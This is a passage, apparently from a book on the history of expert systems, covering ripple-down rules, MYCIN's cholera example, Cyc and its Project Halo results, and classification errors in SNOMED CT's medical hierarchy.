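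This is a good reason for correcting that report, but as a general rule it would recommend a higher dose for everyone who takes thyroxine, including people whose dose is right. The engineer therefore has to work out what the doctor took for granted, such as the high TSH, and add it to the new rule. The engineer also has to add "not taking thyroxine" to the old rule, and perhaps to others that mention high TSH, then rerun old cases to check that no comments have become worse.

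### Ripple-down rules

Compton's solution, ripple-down rules, leaves the old rule as it is and attaches the correction to it as an exception. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule. The thyroid example might develop like this:

| Rule | Where it applies | Condition | Comment | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every report | TSH is high and thyroxine is low | Underactive thyroid | Ann, who has had no treatment |
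| 2 | Exception to rule 1 | The patient takes thyroxine | Consider a higher dose | Ben, treated for a year |
| 3 | Exception to rule 2 | Treatment began less than a month ago | Too early to judge the dose | Carol, treated for two weeks |

The program tests rule 1 first. If its conditions hold, the program tests its exceptions, then any exceptions to those, and uses the comment from the last rule that holds. Carol satisfies all three rules, so her report carries the third comment. A patient who takes thyroxine and has normal TSH does not satisfy rule 1, so the program never tests rule 2. The doctor's short reason is enough because the program uses it only in the context where the doctor gave it.

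When the doctor rejects the comment on Carol's report, the program compares her with Ben, whose case is stored with the rule that produced the comment. It lists the differences, and the doctor chooses one that justifies a new comment. The chosen condition is false for Ben, so the new rule cannot change his report. It could change the reports of other patients only if they fell under rule 2, so a maintainer has far fewer cases to check than after adding a rule like rule D.

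Networks with exceptions to exceptions, such as the one about the nautilus and its shell, have a similar structure. But in this form of ripple-down rules, each report ends up under exactly one rule, so two exceptions cannot give it conflicting comments, whereas the links in the Nixon diamond lead to conflicting conclusions.

When Compton's group rebuilt Garvan ES1 in this form, it replaced 650 complicated rules with about 550 simpler ones. The group could then add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the group was rebuilding a system whose knowledge it had already worked out.

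One drawback of the method is that a fact has to be entered separately under each rule it affects. If taking thyroxine also affects how a doctor should interpret low TSH, someone has to add a separate exception under the rule for low TSH. This repetition did not make the rebuilt Garvan system larger than the original, but anyone who wanted to know everything it contained about thyroxine would have had to look in many places.

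### PEIRS and the work left to experts

The successor to Garvan ES1, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System (PEIRS), covered thyroid tests, blood gas measurements and several other groups of tests. It grew to more than 950 rules in its first nine months. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance alongside routine duties, without needing programming skills. PEIRS provided comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day.

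*Ripple down rules* describes correcting wrong interpretations as a minor daily task for the pathologist. Building the knowledge base and maintaining it had become the same activity, so the group did not need a long series of interviews before the system could be useful. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases and receive its comments, not because of a problem with the rules.

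The daily correction still takes an expert's time and must continue as long as new kinds of case appear. RippleDown is a commercial product based on the method. According to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020), an expert must review and approve every report that is the first of its kind before a clinician receives it. The expert can then decide whether to automate the release of later reports of that kind.

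The method also depends on someone noticing that a comment is wrong. If nobody does, the program repeats the mistake on every similar case. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to address this by making a program detect cases beyond its competence and alert an expert.

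## Cases outside the intended domain, and Cyc's attempt to cover them

Ripple-down rules work because an expert looks at each new kind of case. Most expert systems of the 1980s had no expert doing this, and their builders relied on users to enter suitable cases. McCarthy used cholera to show what could happen when a user entered an unsuitable one.

### The cholera example

If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN rejected bacteria names that were not in its knowledge base, but it accepted this one, so the user had no warning that the advice was incomplete.

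In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy points out that MYCIN's rules lead from facts about the patient to a recommended treatment without predicting what the treatment will do. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about its effects, but only their conclusions went into the program, so a user could not ask what would happen if this patient took penicillin, or when the patient would probably be ready to go home.

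Adding the usual kind of prediction would not have been enough, because the programs McCarthy knew of represented an event by describing the new situation it produced. In such a program, an antibiotic would turn an infected patient into a patient without the bacteria. But in cholera, the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, and that loss is likely to be fatal. McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem to find a convenient way of expressing what people know about concurrent events.

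A maintainer could have added a rule to MYCIN that recommends fluids whenever the organism is the cholera bacterium. But any fast-moving disease can kill a patient before a drug takes effect, and the maintainer would have had to foresee each of these diseases and write a rule for it. A better hierarchy would not have helped either, because MYCIN could have classified bacteria perfectly and still given the same advice.

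McCarthy also acknowledged that a physician would presumably know the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. When he asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, some said yes, provided someone kept its knowledge up to date. Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of thinking users are idiots.

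In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, a member of the audience proposed that, for safety, at least two of the program, the physician and the patient must have common sense. MYCIN had none, so both the physician and the patient would need it, but someone with severe cholera is too ill to question a prescription.

### Examples and failure rates

McCarthy gave only this example as evidence that MYCIN did not recognise its limits, and he did not estimate how often a doctor would encounter such a case. The tests of MYCIN, INTERNIST-I and XCON do not provide an estimate either, because they used cases that the programs were meant to handle. INTERNIST-I's builders excluded cases involving diseases it did not cover.

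A failure rate outside the domain is also hard to define, because nobody can draw a fair sample of everything a program was not built for. A hospital could have measured something more useful by running a program on every patient admitted and finding what share of those with conditions outside its scope received confident wrong advice. MYCIN never went into use on the wards, so nobody collected such figures for it. The cholera case shows that a dangerous failure was possible and how it came about, but not how common such failures were.

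### Reasoning from causes

One remedy is to give a program a model of how its subject works, so that it can reason about cases that no rule covers. Bobrow and colleagues divided expert systems into three grades by how far their builders had taken this approach.

In a "low-road" system, programmers write the knowledge directly into Lisp code, as they did for much of DENDRAL. Such programs run fast, and the approach suits a small body of knowledge that seldom changes. A "middle-road" system, such as MYCIN, has an explicit knowledge base made up mostly of ready-made tactics for one task. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and it had no model of the healthy body, how diseases cause symptoms, or how treatments cure diseases. Bobrow and colleagues noted that the knowledge bases of such systems often do not specify the limits of what they contain.

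A "high-road" system has a fairly complete account of the principles of its subject and can use it for more than one purpose. One example was SOPHIE, which reasoned about physical devices. For many kinds of device, it could predict the states the device should pass through for given inputs. If the real output differed from the prediction, it used the same knowledge to work out which broken part might be responsible, so its builders did not have to list every fault with its symptoms. A medical program of this kind could in principle have tracked a cholera patient's fluid loss alongside the antibiotic's effects and predicted that the patient would die before the antibiotic worked.

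Such programs were slow because they took very small steps. One of MYCIN's rules could go straight from a blood count to a likely organism, whereas a program reasoning from first principles had to derive every step in between. Bobrow and colleagues reported in 1986 that high-road systems were usually too slow for large practical problems and that people used them only for research. The INTERNIST-I team had already abandoned a detailed causal network for similar reasons. A causal model is also limited to the causes its builders included, so a circuit model cannot explain a failure caused by spilled coffee if they left out spills.

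Bobrow and colleagues instead advised companies to choose their problems carefully. They considered a task suitable if it took an expert an hour or two. They called common-sense knowledge "a tar pit that should be avoided" and warned against tasks that depended on complicated causes or on the timing of events, all of which the cholera case involves.

Their own project, PRIDE, handled missing knowledge in another way. It helped engineers at Xerox design the rollers that carry paper through a copier, and its builders assumed that the knowledge base would never be complete. If a design broke a constraint, such as a minimum ratio between the widths of two rollers, the program tried the remedies stored with that constraint. If none worked, it prompted the engineer for guidance. This works only when the program can detect a problem. The cholera bacterium broke no constraint in MYCIN, so a similar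 design would not have triggered a request for help.

### The hypothesis behind Cyc

In late 1984 Douglas Lenat left Stanford to build the large common-sense knowledge base that others were avoiding. He started the Cyc project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's complaint about brittleness and proposed that one knowledge base could overcome both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

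The Cyc project's argument about brittleness began with the observation that when people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge, and then on analogies with other subjects. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of the treatment as a war and consider how to contain the infection. A program could do the same only if it had the general knowledge and also knew something about war.

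Cyc's builders also expected its breadth to make new knowledge easier to add, because people could copy and edit existing entries. Suppose a doctor wants to write rules about patients, but Cyc has no entry for them. The doctor can copy the entry for students, which already records that students are people who receive a service, then change the service to medical care and add that something is typically wrong with a patient's health. A knowledge base with only a few hundred entries may not have one close enough to copy, but a match becomes more likely as it grows. The builders therefore expected additions to get easier as Cyc grew, whereas DEC had found that XCON became harder to change.

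Lenat and colleagues admitted that some of their ideas might fail, and in particular that their methods for reasoning by analogy might not work on a large scale. One difficulty is that many matches are useless, such as the match between juries, which have 12 members, and doughnuts, which shops sell by the dozen.

### How general knowledge could find exceptions to a rule

They illustrated their proposal with a rule that any medical expert system might contain: if a doctor asks whether a patient has something and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule looks sensible to people because they already know about doctors, patients and interviews. In an ordinary expert system, those words are only labels, and the rule would work the same way if its author replaced them with code numbers.

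The rule will sometimes give a wrong answer, for example when a patient lies about using illegal drugs. A maintainer can add an exception for each topic that people might lie about, but they may overlook some topics and will need to revise the list as attitudes change.

In their design, the expert would first have to tell Cyc what kind of thing an interview question is. The expert searches down the concept hierarchy and places it under "querying". Cyc can then work out possible exceptions:

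1. A query involves communication in both directions, as well as an act of remembering by each person.
2. The entry for communicating contains two constraints. The recipient must be able to understand the message, and the sender must want to communicate it.
3. The entry for remembering requires the memory to be accurate.
4. Cyc collects these constraints, applies them to the doctor and the patient, and reverses each one.

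Six exceptions can arise when a doctor questions a patient. The patient may not have understood the question or may not have wanted to answer truthfully. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply or may not really have wanted to ask. Either of them may have remembered something wrongly. Cyc could use general knowledge to set aside unlikely exceptions. For example, a doctor probably isn't trying to mislead a patient, because doctors provide a service to patients.

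The interview rule inherits these constraints through the concept hierarchy, which was therefore central to Lenat's solution for brittle rules. Similarly, an entry for medical treatment might require that the patient survive until the treatment takes effect. A treatment rule would then not apply to a patient who would die sooner, which is the exception MYCIN needed for cholera.

A list of exceptions gives the program things to check, but the program would still need another way to find out whether a particular patient was lying. Lenat and colleagues also acknowledged that the list could never be complete, because someone could always examine each step in more detail. For example, the patient might be deaf, and the doctor might take the silence for "I don't know".

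### Six meanings of "Grebes have small wings"

Cyc's original plan was to represent about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Between 10 and 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing, finishing in about 1993. The team wanted to include both the facts in each article and the facts its author assumed every reader knew.

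Lenat and colleagues started with an article on coke, the fuel made from coal. The article left out that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that people make coke and smelt metal because the products are worth more than the materials. They were surprised by how much of common sense concerns economics and human motives.

Even explicit statements could be ambiguous. Lenat and colleagues found six things that "small" might refer to in "Grebes have small wings". The table applies them to an invented grebe with wings 12 centimetres long and body parts that average 6 centimetres in length. In this example, a typical aquatic bird has wings 24 centimetres long and body parts that average 12 centimetres.

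| What might be small | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The length of the grebe's wings | Measured directly | 12 cm |
| The length we would expect from knowing that it is an aquatic bird | Typical aquatic bird's wings | 24 cm |
| The length we would expect from the grebe's other parts | Average part of a grebe | 6 cm |
| Its wings compared with other aquatic birds' wings | 12 ÷ 24 | 0.5 |
| Its wings compared with its own other parts | 12 ÷ 6 | 2 |
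| Its wing-to-body proportion compared with that of other aquatic birds | (12 ÷ 6) ÷ (24 ÷ 12) | 1 |

This grebe's wings are half the usual length but in proportion to its body, which is also half the usual size. The encyclopedia's author meant the last of the six readings. If someone entered the sentence under the fourth reading, Cyc could wrongly infer that grebes have unusual proportions, or fail to infer it when they do.

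The team gave each meaning its own kind of slot. They defined some slots in terms of others, so that Cyc could calculate a ratio from two lengths already in the knowledge base. Once they had done this for wings, they could use the same slots for beaks or table legs. But a person still had to notice the ambiguity and choose the intended meaning. Almost every step of the method required new kinds of slots as well as new concepts.

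### Microtheories

Lenat and colleagues planned for everyone who entered knowledge to use the same terms with the same meanings, and for the program to check that they did. This does not prevent contradictions in a knowledge base meant to cover most of what people believe. For example, drivers keep to the left in Britain but to the right in France, and people cannot fly but Peter Pan can. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so one conflict could make every answer worthless. To avoid this, an author would have to attach the right conditions to every statement, including conditions nobody normally thinks to mention.

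Around 1990 the Cyc project stopped requiring the whole knowledge base to be consistent. It divided the statements into microtheories, groups that share the same assumptions, such as a time, place, subject or work of fiction. Each microtheory must be internally consistent but can contradict others.

Microtheories form a hierarchy of their own. A general microtheory about road traffic might contain the statement that drivers stop at red lights. A microtheory for Britain, below it in the hierarchy, adds that drivers keep left, and one for France adds that they keep right. When a user asks about driving in Leeds, the inference engine uses the British microtheory and everything it inherits from the general one. It does not use the French statement, so it finds no contradiction.

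This makes each addition easier to check. Someone who enters a new fact about British roads only has to compare it with the British microtheory and those connected to it. Ripple-down rules have a similar advantage.

With microtheories, someone has to choose the right one for every statement and question. A question about a British driver who has hired a car in Calais may need French rules about the road and British rules about the driver's licence. The program then needs knowledge about which facts it can carry from one microtheory to another. Without it, the program may overlook a relevant fact or apply one that does not belong. Microtheories remove the conflict between assumptions that hold in different places, but they do not ensure that a program can identify which assumptions hold in an unfamiliar case.

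### Size and effort

Lenat and colleagues had presented Cyc as a ten-year project. Halfway through, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued in their progress report *CYC* that the project might finish in another five years. Lenat (1995) reported that Cyc held about a million assertions, many of them so obvious that stating them to another person would be confusing or insulting. He suggested that the assertions could serve as a standard ontology for the World Wide Web.

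Work on Cyc continued for decades at Cycorp, the company Lenat founded for it. The knowledge base grew to about 30 million assertions and took roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. This averages 15,000 assertions per person-year, though an assertion can be a single simple fact. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn most of the rest by reading, but it never learned this way on the scale he expected.

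### Project Halo's chemistry examination

Cycorp took part in an unusually rigorous outside test in the early 2000s. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to prepare for the same exam to find out what knowledge-based systems could do. One team was from Cycorp, one was from Ontoprise, and one was from SRI International, which worked with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Each team had four months to represent about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook.

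*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes the test and the SRI team's system. The questions resembled those in the Advanced Placement examination, which American high school students can take for college credit. The teams saw them only after Vulcan had locked away the finished systems. They then had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a panel checked that the translations added no helpful information. Three chemists marked the 168 answers and the accompanying explanations.

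| Team | Marks for correct answers | Marks for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, Boeing and the University of Texas | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues estimated that 49 per cent was roughly equivalent to a 3 on the examination's five-point scale, which is enough for credit at many good universities. This was impressive after four months. Early expert systems often answered only one or two types of question, whereas this examination required programs to combine their knowledge in ways nobody had planned. The conversion somewhat overstates the programs' ability, because the test covered only part of the syllabus and people had translated the questions.

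One question concerned a mixture of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. The SRI system found that both were ionic compounds, so it classified the reaction as one in which the compounds exchange partners, producing nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. Nickel hydroxide is insoluble in water, so the system concluded that it would form a precipitate, a solid that separates from the liquid. The system could use the rule for working out the products only after its classifier had recognised the kind of reaction.

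Many of the system's failures came from human error. Its knowledge engineers, who were not chemists, had written that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would know is false. They had also assumed that every question about an ionic equation would involve chemicals in solution, but one question described a chemical heated to 300°C, a small example of a case outside the scope they had imagined.

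Other failures had more to do with recognising limits. One question asked for the acidity of an extremely dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and whether the answer was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and takes the square root:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This corresponds to a pH of about 7.4, which would make the acid slightly alkaline. A good student would realise that this cannot be right and that the shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself. All three systems did very badly on this question. They also failed to explain the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of it, although they used both correctly in calculations. The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* calls this inability to reflect on their own reasoning one of the systems' most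 intriguing shortcomings.

Cycorp scored low partly because of its tactics. When its program could not prove any of the multiple-choice answers, it tried to eliminate answers instead, and it sometimes returned several letters, which earned no marks. Some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages. It did slightly better than the other systems on questions that required detailed answers.

Even so, the result counts against Lenat's hypothesis. Cycorp used only part of the full Cyc, but its knowledge base was still about a hundred times as large as either of the others. If a broad foundation makes a new subject easier to add, Cycorp should have had an advantage over teams given the same four months, but Ontoprise started from nothing and scored higher. The SRI team reused some general knowledge, but Barker and colleagues estimated that this made up only 10 to 20 per cent of its chemistry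 knowledge base.

The examination provides less evidence about the claim that common sense prevents brittleness, because Vulcan had chosen a subject that needed little common sense. Only the free-form questions drew on it to any extent, and SRI's system did clearly better on those than Cycorp's.

The work also cost about $10,000 per page of the textbook. Barker and colleagues concluded that chemists should enter the knowledge themselves, with better tools. *Project Halo Update*, published in 2010, describes a successor called AURA that let experts in physics, chemistry and biology do so.

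### Lenat's case and his critics

Lenat thought the long preparation had been worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of Cyc's "doneness" and said that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge. A company called Lucid was by then selling applications. One helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and gave its reasons for choosing them. Another looked for insider trading. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, so the program inferred that they knew each other and flagged them as a possible case. Few people would bother to write such an obvious fact into a fraud-detection program, so the example illustrates what Lenat hoped common sense would contribute. However, it came from Lucid's chief executive, and the article does not report how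 many such leads were correct.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) presented Cyc as a complement to large language models. They argued that these models produce plausible text that may not be correct, whereas Cyc derives its conclusions step by step from explicit knowledge. A user can inspect every step and trace each piece of knowledge to its source. They proposed 16 requirements for a trustworthy system and argued that meeting them would require combining the two approaches. They were describing the language models of 2023, which were much weaker at reasoning than current ones.

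Being able to inspect each step is an advantage, but the conclusion can still be false. The SRI system could have given a valid argument from its false statement about Lewis acids. Inspecting that argument would help only if the reader knew enough chemistry to notice the mistake.

Lenat and Marcus also claimed that Cyc could reason in real time in a much more expressive logic than most symbolic systems use. The designers of EL had limited what their logic could express to guarantee a quick and complete answer. Cyc's builders could not guarantee this because their language had to express statements about relations and about other statements, so they had to rely on methods that were fast on the questions people asked.

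Critics have focused on how little outsiders could learn from the project. Gary Marcus told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that Cyc had a reputation for being unwieldy and that hardly anything about it had been made public in a decade, although he thought it a serious attempt at everyday inference. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Most publications about Cyc covered how to enter knowledge, with much less on what the program could then do. Cycorp released a free subset, OpenCyc, but later withdrew it.

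Cyc survived as a business. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) mentions large companies in healthcare, finance and energy as customers. This suggests that Cyc can be useful, but its known applications resemble conventional expert systems and tools for combining databases, so it is hard to tell how much the common-sense knowledge added.

A direct test of Lenat's hypothesis would run the same expert system on cases its builders had not foreseen, once with Cyc and once without. Lenat and colleagues had planned to connect Cyc to expert systems from 1988 onwards, but no published comparison of this kind has settled the question. Cyc remains proprietary, so outside researchers cannot easily run the test.

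## SNOMED CT: multiple parents, formal definitions and the errors that remained

Outsiders can examine SNOMED CT much more easily than Cyc. Licensed users in the United States can get it free, and several research groups have audited its hierarchy. In SNOMED CT, unlike in INTERNIST-I, a disease can have any number of parents, and a classifier infers many of the is-a links from formal definitions. The audits still found serious errors, some of which the classifier had spread from a single statement to a whole family of diseases.

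### From pathology codes to SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT began as a set of codes for pathologists, which the College of American Pathologists published in 1965. *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* describes its later development. The codes grew into the Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine (SNOMED) in 1975, and further versions appeared in 1979 and 1993. SNOMED RT came out in 2000. Two years later its developers merged it with Clinical Terms Version 3, a British terminology formerly known as the Read Codes, to make SNOMED CT.

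The early versions of SNOMED had no formal definitions. Schulz and colleagues describe them as a set of atoms with simple rules for combining them into larger expressions. The 1990s version grouped its terms by meaning, under headings such as "topography" and "morphology", and arranged them in a hierarchy. The developers first added definitions in a description logic with SNOMED RT, using a hierarchy that people had built for other purposes.

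Schulz and colleagues found traces of every stage. Near the top of the hierarchy, "device" was next to "domestic, office, and garden artifact". Some links were absurd if taken literally. They implied that London was a kind of "additional value" and that a particular patient's heartburn was a "SNOMED CT concept".

GALEN, a mid-1990s research project, produced the other large medical terminology built on a description logic. Alan Rector of the University of Manchester, one of its developers, wrote in *Clinical Terminology* (1999) that after years of work nobody had yet demonstrated a reusable clinical terminology in widespread use. He thought people had underestimated how much must change when a terminology moves from compiling statistics to supporting software that deals with individual patients. Such software follows every link, including links to odd categories that a statistician can ignore.

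In 2007 nine countries, including Britain and the United States, founded the organisation that took over SNOMED CT and now trades as SNOMED International. It has 54 members and has issued licences to more than 50,000 individuals and organisations (SNOMED International, *Members*). South Africa adopted the terminology in May 2026 (SNOMED International, *The Concept*). National editions can add their own concepts. The National Library of Medicine publishes the US edition, and the September release includes 286 new American concepts (NLM, 2026).

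The January 2004 release of SNOMED CT had 357,135 concepts, of which 269,864 were current and the rest retired. By July 2009 it had more than 289,000 active concepts in 19 separate hierarchies, with 1.5 million relations between concepts. Hospitals use its codes in patient records, and researchers use them to search those records. The largest international network for observational health data has adopted SNOMED CT as its standard for diagnoses, according to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*.

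### Viral meningitis taken apart

Bodenreider, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Investigating subsumption in SNOMED CT*, use viral meningitis to show what a concept contains. Its identifier is 58170007. It has several names, including "abacterial meningitis", and two parents, "infective meningitis" and "viral infections of the central nervous system". It also has seven attributes:

| Attribute | Value |
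|---|---|
| Causative agent | Virus |
| Associated morphology | Inflammation |
| Finding site | Meninges structure |
| Onset | Sudden or gradual |
| Severity | Any of the listed severities |
| Episodicity | Any of the listed episodicities |
| Course | Any of the listed courses |

The first three attributes define the disease. Infective meningitis has a broader cause, "infectious agent". Because SNOMED CT lists viruses under infectious agents, the classifier can infer that viral meningitis is a kind of infective meningitis. If a doctor records only the specific disease, a search for infective meningitis will still find the patient.

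One parent reflects the cause of the disease and the other its location. INTERNIST-I's tree would have forced its builders to choose between them. Bodenreider and colleagues suggest labelling the two links differently, so that a program could reason about causes or locations without mixing them.

The last four attributes are qualifiers, which let a user add detail about a particular patient. Combining existing concepts in this way to express something more specific is called postcoordination. It saves the terminology's editors from listing every combination in advance, but it depends on good definitions. Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and Baader found in *SNOMED CT's Problem List* that asthma allowed six values for severity and that "severe asthma" allowed the same six, so a user could record severe asthma of mild severity. The editors could have defined severe asthma as asthma whose severity is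 severe, but they had left it without a full definition.

The link to infections of the central nervous system needs another kind of reasoning. The meninges, the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, are part of the central nervous system, not a kind of central nervous system, so an is-a link between the two would be false.

### Parts recorded as kinds

In medicine, a disease of a part usually counts as a disease of the whole. Heart disease includes diseases of the valves and the heart muscle, and repairing a retina is an eye operation. But amputating a finger does not count as amputating a hand, although it is an operation on the hand. Similarly, pancarditis is inflammation of the whole heart, so inflammation of the heart muscle alone does not qualify.

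Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, point out that medical language usually leaves this distinction to the reader's knowledge. A classifier needs it in writing. SNOMED CT's solution is to have three concepts for each body part:

- **Entire heart** covers whole hearts.
- **Heart part** covers anything that is part of a heart, but not a whole heart.
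- **Heart structure** covers both, so it is the parent of the other two.

The myocardium, or heart muscle, has its own three concepts, and "myocardium structure" is under "heart part". This is-a link is true. A myocardium is not a kind of heart, but it is a kind of heart part. The classifier can now handle parts without having any notion of what a part is. In the notation used earlier for pneumonia, three diseases might look like this:

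1. Carditis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.HeartStructure
2. Myocarditis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.MyocardiumStructure
3. Pancarditis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.EntireHeart

The classifier correctly makes myocarditis a kind of carditis, because "myocardium structure" is below "heart part", which is below "heart structure". It also correctly avoids making myocarditis a kind of pancarditis, because "myocardium structure" is not below "entire heart".

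GALEN and, early in its development, SNOMED had instead used a rule like the one in EL++ that makes a disease of the nephrons a kidney disease. Researchers thought such rules would make classification intractable. They later proved otherwise, but by then SNOMED had converted to the three-concept scheme, which works in even the simplest description logic.

Seyed and colleagues compared the scheme with several alternatives. With an explicit part-of relation, users could ask directly for the parts of an organ. Authors could also write rules about parts, for example that a left-sided part belongs to a left-sided whole. In preliminary tests, a version that defined "heart structure" as a heart or part of a heart took the longest to classify, probably because of the "or". Users of SNOMED browsers had complained that the extra concepts were cumbersome to search. Seyed and colleagues thought clearer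 labels could solve this and did not recommend abandoning the scheme.

The scheme requires authors to choose correctly among three similar concepts every time they mention a body part. If the definition of "amputation of the foot" uses "foot structure" and that of "amputation of the lower limb" uses "lower limb structure", the classifier will wrongly make the first a kind of the second. Schulz and colleagues found that authors had apparently avoided this false inference by leaving such concepts without full definitions, which also prevented the classifier from finding true ones. They recommended adding a second relation for exact location, to which the rule about parts would not apply.

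Authors have also deliberately broken the scheme. Perirenal tissue surrounds the kidney but is not part of it. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* explains that authors put it under "kidney structure" so that an abscess there would count as a kidney abscess. In the guide, SNOMED International concedes that this practice has introduced "undesirable variation and arbitrariness" and promises to remove it. SNOMED CT records some part-of links separately, but they do not affect the classifier, so it cannot use them to detect an is-a link that contradicts the anatomy.

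### How a foot artery can end up in the pelvis

The most embarrassing errors came from this part of the hierarchy. Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, found that SNOMED CT placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. They traced errors in its anatomy to the three-concept scheme and listed the treatment of branches among the sections that needed systematic rewriting.

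A simplified example shows how branches can cause trouble. The dorsalis pedis artery, on top of the foot, is at the far end of a series of arteries that starts with the iliac arteries in the pelvis. Suppose the terminology contains these links:

1. "Dorsalis pedis artery structure" is under "iliac artery part", because an author has treated a branch as part of the artery that supplies it.
2. "Iliac artery part" is under "iliac artery structure", as the scheme requires.
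3. "Iliac artery structure" is under "pelvis part", because the iliac arteries are in the pelvis.

Is-a links are transitive, so the foot artery is classified as a structure of the pelvis, and any injury to it as a disorder of the pelvis. If the pelvis is classified under the abdomen, a search for abdominal disorders will also return patients with an injured foot artery.

The first and third links each look reasonable alone, but they define the iliac artery differently. In the first it includes all its branches, and in the third it stops at the edge of the pelvis. SNOMED International's own guide has a test that would catch this. One structure is part of another only if all of it is inside the other. The humerus is not part of the shoulder region, for example, because its lower end is at the elbow. By the same test, an artery that includes branches in the foot is not part of the pelvis.

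Multiple parents also make such a mistake easier to overlook, because a concept can have both a correct parent and an incorrect one. ART-DECOR's *Injury of foot*, a record from a Dutch terminology browser, places foot injuries under "traumatic injury of limb" and lists a closed injury of the dorsalis pedis artery beneath them. Someone who checked only this branch would find nothing wrong, even if the artery injury also appeared under pelvic injuries.

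Diabetes became a disorder of the abdomen for another reason. SNOMED's policy was to locate a hormonal disease in the gland that secretes the hormone, which for diabetes is the pancreas, an organ in the abdomen. The problem was that this gave a disease of the whole body the location of one organ, even though the anatomy was correct. Rector and colleagues proposed removing the link to the pancreas from this part of the definition and placing diabetes under disorders of the endocrine system.

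### Embolism as a soft tissue disorder

An embolism occurs when a blood clot, gas bubble or other material lodges in a blood vessel, but SNOMED CT listed it as a disorder of soft tissue. Someone reported this on the SNOMED maintainers' issue tracker, citing the article by Rector and colleagues. Dewenter (2016) investigated the issue for the maintainers in *IHTSDO-731 (artf222308) Issues with Site, Review disorders of blood vessels and nerves*.

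The cause was a single link that put "blood vessel structure" under "soft tissue structure". An embolism is in a blood vessel, so the link also placed it in soft tissue, and any disorder in soft tissue is a soft tissue disorder. The same classification applied to the 20 concepts directly below embolism, such as fat embolism and air embolism, and to everything below them. Aortic aneurysms and high blood pressure became soft tissue disorders in the same way.

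This link, unlike the one from a foot artery to the pelvis, is true under one common definition. Dewenter quotes a cancer dictionary in which soft tissue includes muscle, fat, blood vessels and other supporting tissue, but not bone. A related document in the tracker listed three meanings of the term: a category of tumours, a category of sites for disorders outside the bones, and everything in a medical image except mineralised bone and teeth. A radiologist may call a blood vessel soft tissue, but a researcher searching for soft tissue disorders is unlikely to want every patient with a clot in the lung.

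Dewenter suggested retiring the link between embolism and soft tissue disorders and giving embolism a different parent. But according to the tracker, the link was inferred, which means the classifier had produced it. As long as blood vessels remain under soft tissue and the definitions stay the same, the classifier will produce it again. This is why Rector and colleagues had advised maintainers to trace every error to its root cause and avoid local patches.

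Fixing the root cause is much more work, because it affects every disorder of the blood vessels and nerves. Dewenter estimated that it would take two person-months to find the affected concepts and about three more to develop the new definitions and guidance, and recommended starting with one or two limited cases. The first draft of this analysis dates from March 2015, almost four years after Rector and colleagues published their article.

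The underlying link seems to have remained after the review. Find-A-Code's *Structure of artery of right foot 792830009* reproduces the record of a concept that SNOMED International added in January 2020. One path to it runs through "structure of soft tissue of foot", so at least some arteries were still classified under soft tissue four years after Dewenter's report. The record shows only a selection of paths, so it does not show whether foot arteries are still classified under the pelvis.

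A classifier can apply one statement to many concepts. According to the IHTSDO, as SNOMED International was then known, SNOMED's editors had used an attribute for the typical signs of a disease 288 times by October 2009, and after classification it affected 4,600 concepts, an average of 16 per statement. This saves a great deal of work, but an error in one statement spreads to every concept that inherits it.

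### What the audits measured

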